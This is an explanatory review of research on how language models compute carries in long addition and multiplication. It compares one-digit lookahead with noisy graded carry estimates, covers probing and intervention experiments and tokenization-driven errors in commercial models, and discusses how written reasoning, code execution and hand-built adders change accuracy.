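A score above the published prediction therefore doesn't always show that a model looks beyond the next column. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Baeumel and colleagues tested the older Gemma 7B, giving it one solved example before each problem. It got the first digit right 98.1%, 96.5% and 90.7% of the time for two, three and four operands. All three scores exceed the published predictions, but sensible guessing from the next column alone could explain the scores for three and four operands. Only the two-operand score requires information from beyond that column.

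Accuracy on whole answers fell much faster. These figures, also from the first version, are for problems without a solved example:

| Operands | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 15.1% | 25.9% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

One-digit lookahead can explain only part of this. Nothing carries into the units column, so the rule always gets the last two digits of an answer right, however many operands there are. In a four-digit answer to a four-operand sum, it can get only the first two digits wrong. If it gets each of them right 85% of the time, it gets about 72% of such answers completely right, well above the accuracy of any of the three models.

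The models' errors on the last digits show that limited lookahead is not their only problem. With four operands, Mistral got the units digit right 64% of the time and Gemma 7B 58%, although the units digit requires no lookahead. Both did better on the first digit, at 79% and 83%. A wrong first digit can make later digits wrong too, as when a model writes 400 instead of 398, but there were too few wrong first digits to account for all the wrong units digits. Llama got 96% of the units digits right but only 64% of the tens digits, which require looking ahead just one column.

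With many operands, accuracy on even the first digit falls far below the prediction. For eight operands, the published prediction is 66%, but Mistral scored 44% and Gemma 7B scored 16%. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums with so many operands in training.

### Carries between three-digit tokens

Llama 3 8B made no mistakes on the doubtful three-digit sums, so its first digit there must depend on the units, two columns away. To see whether it looks as far ahead across tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens of three digits each. The important digit is the thousands digit, the last one in the first token. They also tested Llama 3 70B, with these results for that digit on 100 sums of each kind:

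| Example | Carry into the thousands | Llama 3 70B, thousands digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 111234 + 111514 = 222748 | None | 79% |
| 111721 + 111435 = 223156 | From the hundreds, which sum to 11 | 67% |
| 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | From the tens, through hundreds that sum to 9 | 48% |

Llama 3 8B showed a similar sharp drop on the third kind. If these models fully added the next group of digits before writing the first token, they would get 1,016 for 382 + 634 and carry correctly. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the lookahead covers one digit even in a model with three-digit tokens.

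The evidence for the larger model is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Llama 3 70B got at least a fifth of the thousands digits wrong even when there was nothing to carry. A direct carry, which one-digit lookahead should handle, seems to have lowered its accuracy by another 12 points, though with 100 sums per set that drop could be partly chance. The test also had no set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and nothing carries, so we can't tell a model that can't work out the carry from one that leans towards not carrying.

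The two tests on Llama 3 8B suggest that how far ahead the model looks depends on what it has to write next. The model resolves a cascade reliably when all the columns involved belong to the token it is writing, but much less reliably when the cascade starts in a later token. The small transformers that Baeumel and colleagues trained in 2026 showed a similar dependence.

### Later tests

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied two-operand sums of up to 100 digits in larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the errors occurred at close carries, where a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. They cite the lookahead explanation for these errors, but their results don't test it directly, because one-digit lookahead is enough for about half of close carries. A total of 9 can come from digits that sum to 9 without an incoming carry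 or to 8 with one, and a total of 10 can come from digits that sum to 10 without a carry or to 9 with one. A short lookahead should cause errors only where the digits sum to 9, so sorting the errors by digit sum would test the explanation.

Models that write out their working don't have to produce the leading digit first, and long carries can be among their easier cases. Dalton tested three training stages of Olmo 3 7B on additions with the working shown. All three did best on sums in which a carry ran through every column, getting 96.8% to 100% right. They did worst on sums whose digits suggested carrying but didn't produce a long chain, getting 65.6% to 73.8% right.

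## Is the carry inside a language model a yes-or-no signal or a graded quantity?

Under the one-digit lookahead hypothesis, a carry is either determined or guessed at random. Wen and colleagues argue that language models instead estimate the carry on a continuous scale and then round down. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token, on 10,000 additions of three 10-digit numbers. With three operands the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so the question is whether the model represents one of these whole numbers or a value in between.

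### The carry before rounding

The carry potential of a column is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. Its whole-number part is the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6.

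We can get the same number by adding everything to the right of the hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and moving the decimal point two places left to get 1.51. The digits after the point, 51, are the last two digits of the answer. If the potential is just below a whole number, those last two digits start with a 9, and if it is just above, they start with a 0.

### How noise would produce errors

Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate is the true carry potential plus random noise. The noise is Gaussian, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation σ. Let d be the part of the potential after the decimal point. Rounding down gives a carry that is too small if the noise is below −d, and one that is too large if the noise is 1 − d or more. If Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, then

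chance of an error = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

With σ = 0.05, the value estimated for Qwen3-4B, a potential of 1.51 is almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so an error is practically impossible. A potential of 1.96 is only 0.04, or 0.8 standard deviations, from 2, so the chance of an error is Q(0.8), about 21%. At exactly 2, half of all estimates fall below the threshold and give a carry of 1.

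To compare this with the model's real errors, the researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. The errors did cluster near whole numbers and were rare halfway between them. The formula's curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80), counting only digits that were off by one. It explained about 70% in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B.

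The curve has roughly the right shape, but it seems to predict too few errors. Averaged over all potentials, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.8σ per digit, or 4% for σ = 0.05. That implies the following shares of completely correct answers, if every digit except the last is equally at risk:

| Model and operands | σ | Whole answers right, implied by σ | Whole answers right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
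| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 0.05 | 67% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 10 digits | 0.07 | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 0.05 | 61% | 56% |

This check is rough because the first and last digits of an answer don't follow the curve, but the gap is large for the two smaller models. Most of Qwen3-4B's errors are off by one, so the missing errors can't all be of another kind. Either the noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian, or some digits are much noisier than others.

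The estimated noise, σ, also rises steeply with the number of operands, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At σ = 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers gives an error almost 5% of the time. Wen and colleagues suspect that the noise rises because attention is spread more thinly when there are more numbers to collect, but they did not test this.

### Noise or a short lookahead?

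For sums of two numbers, the noise model and one-digit lookahead disagree about which sums are hard. These are their predicted error rates for the first digit, using σ = 0.05 for the noise:

| Sum | Tens column sum | Carry potential at the hundreds | One-digit lookahead | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 250 + 140 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 148 + 149 = 297 | 8 | 0.97 | 0% | 27% |
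| 251 + 150 = 401 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

The last row is the clearest test. Tens digits that sum to 10 always carry, so a model that uses only that column always gets the carry right, but a model that uses a noisy estimate of 1.01 will often get a value below 1 and miss the carry.

The published data don't include this test. Baeumel and colleagues found almost no errors when the tens digits summed to 10 or more, but they did not report the sums of exactly 10 separately. If the digits in that set are otherwise random, the tens digits sum to exactly 10 in about a fifth of the 100 problems, and noise of 0.05 would produce only two or three wrong first digits in the whole set. Bie and colleagues count errors by column total, which doesn't separate these sums either.

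The noise model does better on the sums whose tens digits add up to 9. With random units digits and σ = 0.05, it predicts a wrong first digit in 32% of these sums when the units carry and 24% when they don't, an average of 28%. Pure one-digit lookahead predicts 50%. Mistral 7B was wrong in 26% of them, so the noise model's 28% is a good match, given that σ was estimated from another model and a different task. The older Gemma 7B was wrong in only 17%, and matching that would require a lower σ.

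With three operands, the two accounts are harder to tell apart, because one-digit lookahead also predicts errors near whole numbers. Its doubtful column sums are those ending in 8 or 9, and they occur only when the potential is within 0.2 of a whole number. For long random operands, the predicted error rates are:

| Distance from the nearest whole number | One-digit lookahead | Noise, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
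| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 0% | under 0.01% |

A cluster of errors at whole numbers is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a graded carry. The narrowness of the cluster is evidence against one-digit lookahead. But looking two columns ahead would make the lookahead curve ten times narrower, so a model that sometimes checks one column and sometimes two could produce a curve close to the observed one without any graded estimate.

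Wen and colleagues report an error that is hard to explain by one-digit lookahead. A Qwen3 model gave 1315289000060 for 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, which equals 1315288899060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions place, which should be an 8. The hundred-thousands digits sum to 7, and the largest possible carry into that column is 2, so that column alone rules out a carry into the millions. The carry potential is 0.899, and at that value noise of 0.05 would cause an error about 2% of the time. After the wrong 9, the model wrote 000060 instead of 899060, which kept its answer close to the true sum. Mistral and Gemma also tend to do this.

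A single example can't show how common such errors are. Sorting all the first errors by the sum of the next column would show this, and the existing data should be enough to do it.

### Strands between the digits

The second argument for a graded carry comes from how the model's activations are arranged. Wen and colleagues used UMAP to plot Qwen3-4B's last-layer activations from just before it wrote the fifth digit of the answer. UMAP reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible.

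The plot shows ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next. Within each cluster, the points are sorted by the incoming carry. Strands of points link neighbouring clusters, and each strand contains the sums whose column sums end in the same digit. If the column sum ends in 1, for example, the strand runs from the cluster for 1 (no carry) to the cluster for 2 (a carry of 1) and then the cluster for 3 (a carry of 2). The carry potential rises along the strand, and most wrong answers lie in the gaps between clusters.

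UMAP can create or break connections when it flattens the data, so the plots are best treated as illustrations. The researchers also measured each vector's distance from the centre of a group with a known carry in the original 2,560 dimensions. This distance rose as the vector's carry potential moved away from the group's in either direction, so the ordering is not just a product of the plot. The ordering was less clear for column sums ending in 8 or 9, where a carry can turn a 9 into a 0.

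The harder problem is that a yes-or-no carry could produce the same pattern. At the last layer, a vector halfway between the clusters for 4 and 5 may only mean that the model gives the two digits similar probabilities. Those probabilities would be closest near a threshold, so the gap between them would also vary with the carry potential.

Comparing potentials of 1.3 and 1.7 might separate the two explanations, because both clearly give a carry of 1 but a graded estimate would still differ between them. However, the 3 and the 7 are also the next digits of the answer, which the model may have already started to work out.

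### Pushing an answer along a strand

Wen and colleagues also ran a causal test. Among sums whose column sum ends in 3, they found the direction from the average vector for a correct 4 (a carry of 1) to the average for a correct 5 (a carry of 2). They then pushed individual last-layer vectors along this direction until the answer changed. They report the size of the push for four sums:

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push that changed the digit |
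|---|---|---|---|
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |

The two wrong answers, both close to the threshold, took smaller pushes than the two correct ones. But however the model represents carries, a push from a typical 4 towards a typical 5, made just before the output, should turn a 4 into a 5, and a smaller push should be enough when the model was already close to outputting 5. The test therefore shows that wrong answers lie near the boundary between digits, but it gives little evidence that the model adds with a graded carry.

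Intervening earlier, between layer 24 and about layer 30, would be more informative. Probes found almost nothing about the current digit before layer 24, where information about the column sum and the carry potential appeared together. The probes improved most sharply on the outputs of the attention layers. Applying the model's own output step to intermediate layers revealed the digit only from about layer 30. Between these layers, researchers could try to raise the estimated potential by 0.5. If the model uses a graded estimate, this should raise the carry when the potential is 1.62 but not when it is 1.36.

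### A stage in learning?

Models may have a graded carry only until they have fully learned to add. Wen and colleagues examined two of the small addition models that Quirke and colleagues had trained. In the one that had not finished learning, strands joined the digit clusters and the errors gathered near whole numbers, while the clusters in the fully trained one were more isolated. The greater isolation is consistent with the abrupt switch between answer digits that Quirke and colleagues found in their accurate models.

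Still smaller models behaved more as if they had a yes-or-no signal. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes one-layer transformers that treated the hundreds place of an answer as a marker for a carry from the tens. On three sets of sums that needed a true hundreds digit, they got 0%, 0% and 0.7% right, and they gave the marker digit a much higher score than the correct one. But these results concern only the digit a model writes, and a model could round a graded estimate before writing a yes-or-no marker.

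### Reading the right digit from a wrong answer

The carry is the main source of Qwen3-4B's errors. In one sample of 705 wrong digits, 657 were off by one. The researchers also trained a probe to read the complete column sum, from 0 to 27, on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong, and the probe was right 89% of the time. The model had therefore usually added the column correctly, even when it wrote the wrong digit.

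On other balanced sets, probes read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. A probe trained to estimate the carry potential gave the right carry 92.1% of the time after rounding down. The lower figure is weak evidence against a graded code, because that probe was trained to minimize its average error rather than to classify values as above or below a threshold.

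Wen and colleagues used two of these probes to correct the model as it wrote. One reads the last digit of the column sum and the other estimates the carry potential. The method works like this:

1. Take every potential within a tolerance δ of the estimate and round each one down. This gives the plausible carries.
2. If the column sum plus a plausible carry gives the model's digit, keep the digit.
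3. Otherwise, replace it with the digit that the two probes imply.

Suppose the probes read a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.48. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only plausible carry is 1, so the method would change a 5 to a 6. If the potential were 1.95, a carry of 2 would also be plausible, and the method would accept either 6 or 7.

The table gives the share of completely correct answers. In the last column, the prediction of a single probe trained to read the correct digit replaces the model's own.

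| Model | Unchanged | Two probes, δ = 0 | Two probes, δ = 0.1 | One probe for the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.7% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 43.9% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the two probes corrected 30% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98% of its right ones unchanged. Without a tolerance, they corrected 44% but made 6% of the right digits wrong, which was enough to lower the number of correct answers. We would expect this if the estimated potential is least reliable near a threshold.

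The gains are modest and not specific to a graded carry. The single probe, which does not use the carry potential, did better in two of the three models. In Qwen3-4B, it corrected only 32% of the wrong digits. Sun and colleagues could recover the correct first digit from most wrong answers to shorter sums, but a probe seems able to recover much less of the right answer on these longer sums.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the method the true carry and left the column sum to the probe, and 96.0% of Qwen3-4B's digits were right. With the true column sum and the estimated carry, only 90.5% were right. The carry estimate is therefore less reliable than the column-sum estimate, though some of its errors may come from the probe and not from the model.

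### Larger carries in multiplication

In multiplication, a carry can't be a yes-or-no signal, because each column adds up products of digits. In 99 × 99 = 9801, the units column is 9 × 9 = 81 and carries 8. The tens column is 81 + 81 + 8 = 170 and carries 17.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the noise model also describes multiplication errors. They gave Qwen3.5-2B all 8,100 products of two 2-digit numbers and fitted the same curve. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, worse than a flat line at the average error rate, which ignores the carry potential and would score 0. The errors were spread over the whole range of carry potentials instead of gathering near whole numbers.

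This doesn't refute the model for addition, since a multiplication can also go wrong in the partial products. Many of the errors clearly weren't caused by a carry that was off by one. Across all the problems, up to 3-digit by 4-digit multiplication, Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits. Of these, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. An off-by-one error always changes a digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of these wrong digits can be off by one.

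Bolton and colleagues think the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit a wave code with a period of 2. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, most errors in the highest columns of the longest products were off by one, 64% in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands.

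In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers only to multiply two 4-digit numbers, a task that involves large carries. They wrote all numbers units first. After ordinary training, a two-layer model got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the outer digits of the answer but not the middle ones, which depend on the most digit pairs. The same two-layer model reached 100% when its training examples first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed.

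In the successful model, a linear probe could read each column total, including the carry, much more accurately than in the failed one. Dividing a column total by ten gives the next column's carry potential to one decimal place, such as 17.0 for a total of 170. A model that represents the total linearly therefore has something close to the graded quantity that Wen and colleagues describe. When Bai and colleagues added a second training goal, predicting this running total, the model learned to multiply without seeing any worked steps. So the total is useful to represent, although a probe alone can't show that the first successful model used it.

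### A ring of carries

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) reports a simpler way to make the same task learnable, which is to put a space between digits. The researchers trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million 4-digit by 4-digit products, with the leading digit written first and no intermediate steps shown. The three models trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, and the one model trained without spaces got 1%.

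A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between digits, the model must compute the next answer digit at the position that holds the current one. With spaces, it predicts each digit from a position that holds no digit. The researchers think this is why spaces help, but spaces also give the model more positions to compute in, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

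The carry into a column can be as large as 30 in these products. After the fourth layer, the vectors at the space before the thousands digit form a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. By the last layer, the ring is gone and the vectors are grouped by the digit the model is about to write.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers copied the vector at that space from one product to another. They paired products with different carries into the thousands but, wherever possible, the same column sum. Suppose the column sum is 47 in both. A carry of 10 makes the total 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 makes the total 52 and the digit 2. If copying the vector transfers the smaller carry, the 7 should become a 2.

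When they copied the vector after the third layer, the digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases. This rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth. Copying any other position at those layers had almost no effect. They also varied the difference between the two carries and compared the new digit with the model's original digit. In this test, the thousands digit moved by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

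This is much stronger causal evidence than the pushes in Qwen3-4B, because it comes from before the last layer and predicts a specific digit for each pair of carries. However, the paired products have the same column sum, so the copied vector could contain the column total instead of the carry and the predictions would be identical. Testing pairs whose column sums end in different digits would show which one it contains.

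The carry reaches some other columns less directly. For the ten-thousands digit, copying the vector at the space before it had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked in only 15% of cases. After the third and fourth layers, the information was at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, where copying worked in 36% to 39% of cases. The model writes the hundred-thousands digit first and needs the same carry to compute it.

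The remaining errors were mostly in the middle digits and almost always off by one. A carry that is slightly too large or too small would cause this, but so would a small error in the angle of the answer digit, because these models also place the digits on a circle.

The ring shows that a transformer can represent a carry as one of many ordered values. But the researchers arranged the points by whole-number carries, so the ring might be continuous or have about thirty separate positions. If it represents a carry potential, products with potentials of 7.1 and 7.9 should sit at different angles even though both carry 7.

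## What mistakes do large commercial models make on long additions?

Most companies don't publish the weights of their commercial models, so outside researchers can't probe the activations and have to study the models' mistakes instead. Bie and colleagues at Google collected thousands of these mistakes in early 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and the open model Gemma 3 27B.

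Every system received 100 pairs of random numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums in total, with an instruction to write just the answer. The lenient scoring ignored commas and accepted a response with several numbers if one of them was correct.

Every system except the one using code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones, though. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can do hidden reasoning before they reply, and Bie and colleagues don't report how much the models did. A wrong answer may therefore come from a mistake in that reasoning rather than a carry the network miscalculated in a single forward pass.

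### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

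In a close carry error, the model carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when it totals 10. For example, it might start its answer to 10 + 19 with a 3, or its answer to 11 + 19 with a 2. To find these errors, the researchers located the first wrong digit from the left in each answer and checked whether it was one too high when the column to its right totaled 9, or one too low when that column totaled 10.

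Misalignments and close carries together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. They account for 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma's. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and sometimes had thousands of digits.

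On sums of 40 to 80 digits, an answer with a close carry error usually took only a few changes to correct, while a misaligned answer was often wrong in almost every digit.

Close carries are also much more common than chance would suggest. Only about 19% of random-digit columns total 9 or 10, so randomly scattered off-by-one errors would seldom fall next to the matching total. Bie and colleagues found these two combinations far more often than any other pairing of a wrong digit with a neighbouring total.

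### Slipping by one token

The most common misalignment in these models is one token, so its size in digits depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o splits numbers into groups of three digits, and its most common shift was three places. Claude Opus 4.1, whose token counts rise by one for every three digits, also shifted most often by three places. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to use a separate token for each digit, most often shifted by one place.

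GPT-5's three-digit tokens also made it more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits from the left, so a 21-digit number becomes seven full tokens, while a 20-digit number becomes six full tokens and one with two digits. Misalignment rates rose and fell with the same period of three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models that read single digits.

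The models may have trouble working out which places a token covers. Token boundaries fall at the thousands, millions and so on in a 21-digit number, but not in a 20-digit number, which ends in a short token. The short token doesn't by itself pair up the wrong digits, because both operands in each sum had the same length and their tokens therefore lined up at every length.

Larger tokens aren't necessarily worse overall. The models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors than the others, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens might help, though uneven ones undo part of the benefit. A number split into three-digit tokens has about a third as many pieces to line up. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of token length.

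When they misaligned the numbers, all the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number to the left relative to the second. This direction is harder to explain. Bie and colleagues tentatively suggest that people tend to write the longer number first, so a model trained on such sums might tend to treat the first number as longer even when it isn't.

### Grouping from the right

An earlier experiment changed the grouping directly. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. Commas in the usual places forced both models to group digits from the right instead of the left. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows:

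| Model | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well as commas in GPT-3.5, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Adding spaces to the prompt, or separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, didn't close the gap, which rules out the extra steps of computation that more tokens might have given the model.

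GPT-3.5's failures with left grouping were concentrated in sums whose answer was longer than both operands, where it got only 8.25% right. It wrote the first three digits correctly but got the fourth wrong in nearly every failure. These are the sums in which the answer's tokens cover different place values from the operands' tokens. The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy.

Carries mattered in the errors that remained when digits were grouped from the right. With this grouping, GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors in a larger test of 1,300 problems. Of these, 24 were off by one in the last digit of an output token. That digit depends on a carry from the next token, and Llama 3 also fails at this carry on six-digit sums.

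GPT-3.5 could also correct the grouping itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Asking for commas only in the answer helped less, so the grouping of the operands mattered too.

### A small risk at every close carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of how close carry errors build up. Suppose a sum contains n close carries, and the language model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. Then

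chance of a correct answer = (1 − p)ⁿ

Longer sums have more close carries, so accuracy falls with length even if each carry is no harder. If the chance of an error on each close carry is p = 2%, a sum with n = 15 of them comes out right with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Roughly a fifth of columns are close carries, so 15 is typical for numbers of about 75 digits. At the same p, accuracy would be 92% for a 20-digit sum with four close carries and 67% for a 100-digit sum with 20.

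To test this, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and kept those that a model either got right or got wrong because of a close carry. For each model, they chose the error probability per close carry, p, that reproduced its overall error rate. Because p was fitted to that rate, they tested the idea against the position of the first error instead. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly k close carries right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks slowly and steadily as k grows.

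The observed positions often followed this curve closely, and Gemma 3 27B fitted it best. The main departure was at the last close carry, where several models made fewer mistakes than predicted. These models were generally more accurate on the lowest digits.

The good fit makes it unlikely that close carry errors come mostly from one stretch of a long number, such as its middle, but it is much less informative about why a given carry fails. If a model failed on 3.8% of columns whose digits sum to 9 and on no others, its average failure rate on close carries would still be 2%, because such columns make up 10 in every 19 close carries. Its first errors would also be spread out in nearly the same way, because the two kinds of column are mixed at random.

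### Four kinds of close carry

Because the column totals in this study include the incoming carry, the published counts include both true cascades and near misses. Sorting the errors by column sum would help distinguish between the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose and the noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose. The examples below show the four possible cases in the tens column. Only the third is a cascade. The table's last two columns give the predicted chance of a wrong carry, with the noise figures averaged over long random numbers.

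| Column sum | Carry in | Total | Example | One-digit lookahead | Noise, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 146 + 145 = 291 | 0% | 12% |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 28% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 147 + 255 = 402 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 152 + 153 = 305 | 0% | 12% |

The published counts combine the first two rows into one total and the last two into another, so they don't show the difference within each pair. Errors in the first and last rows would be evidence against the idea that a model checks only the next column.

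This split would be less informative for very accurate models. If the noise were so small that only 2% of close carries failed, the predicted error rates would be about 3.7% for columns that sum to 9 and 0.1% for the others. Hardly any errors would fall in the first and last rows, as would also happen with a short lookahead.

The column after that would then be worth checking. With so little noise, nearly all the errors should occur where the following column is also a close carry, because only then is the carry potential close enough to a whole number. If a model uses only one column to predict a carry, its errors at sums of 9 should be equally common whatever the following digits are. Bie and colleagues recorded complete answers to 10,000 sums per system, so both splits should be possible without new experiments.

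### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the study, and apparently nobody has published a repeat of the 100-digit test on models from late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from broader tests of easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in families of four related questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

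The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when a family of related questions counted only if the model was consistently right on all of them across repeated attempts. We would expect this gap if small chances of error add up, as in the independence model.

These scores don't measure arithmetic ability, because only 3 of the 136 families test arithmetic and 73% of all the models' wrong answers involved understanding images. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions.

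Multiplication is a more direct sign of progress, since long multiplication involves adding several long numbers. In June 2026, an informal test called *LLM Mental Math* gave models seven multiplications with numbers of up to nine digits, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

Reasoning before the answer may explain much of this. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit ones are beyond frontier models. A perfect score at nine digits is therefore more likely to come from reasoning before the reply than from a single pass through the network.

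### Working it out in writing

How much written steps help depends on how good they are, even though they should remove the need to look ahead. Dalton compared answers with and without working at three stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B. On sums where the model finished both replies, working improved accuracy significantly only at the final stage, by 6.2 percentage points, though this gain wasn't significantly larger than the one at the first stage.

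Dalton also gave each version the steps that another version had written. All three were more accurate when given the final version's steps. The later training had therefore improved the steps the model wrote, and the earlier versions could already use better ones. On six-digit sums, however, the final version often kept writing without ever reaching an answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models on additions of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every ordinary base-ten sum at least once, so the sums were within the models' abilities. This result doesn't show how often the models failed, because a model that succeeded once in 32 attempts would score the same as one that succeeded every time.

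### Leaving the sum to a program

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the carrying itself. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script and was by far the most accurate system on long numbers. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result. The sum of two 100-digit numbers can have 101 digits, and the model has to copy them all in order.

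An exact procedure can also be built into the network. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote an adder directly into the weights of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The added layers work out which columns produce a carry and which pass one on, much as a carry-lookahead circuit does, and then raise the score of the correct next digit.

The agent did this in ten separate sessions. It could use only examples with numbers of up to 12 digits, but the finished models correctly answered all 3,000 test sums per session, on numbers of up to 30 digits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples produced a model that became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

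The written-in adders are still limited because each one detects carries only within a fixed window of columns. Depending on the session, a run of five to eight consecutive columns that each sum to 9 can produce a wrong answer. A test of 3,000 random sums of these lengths has only about a one-in-four chance of containing a run of five or more such columns.
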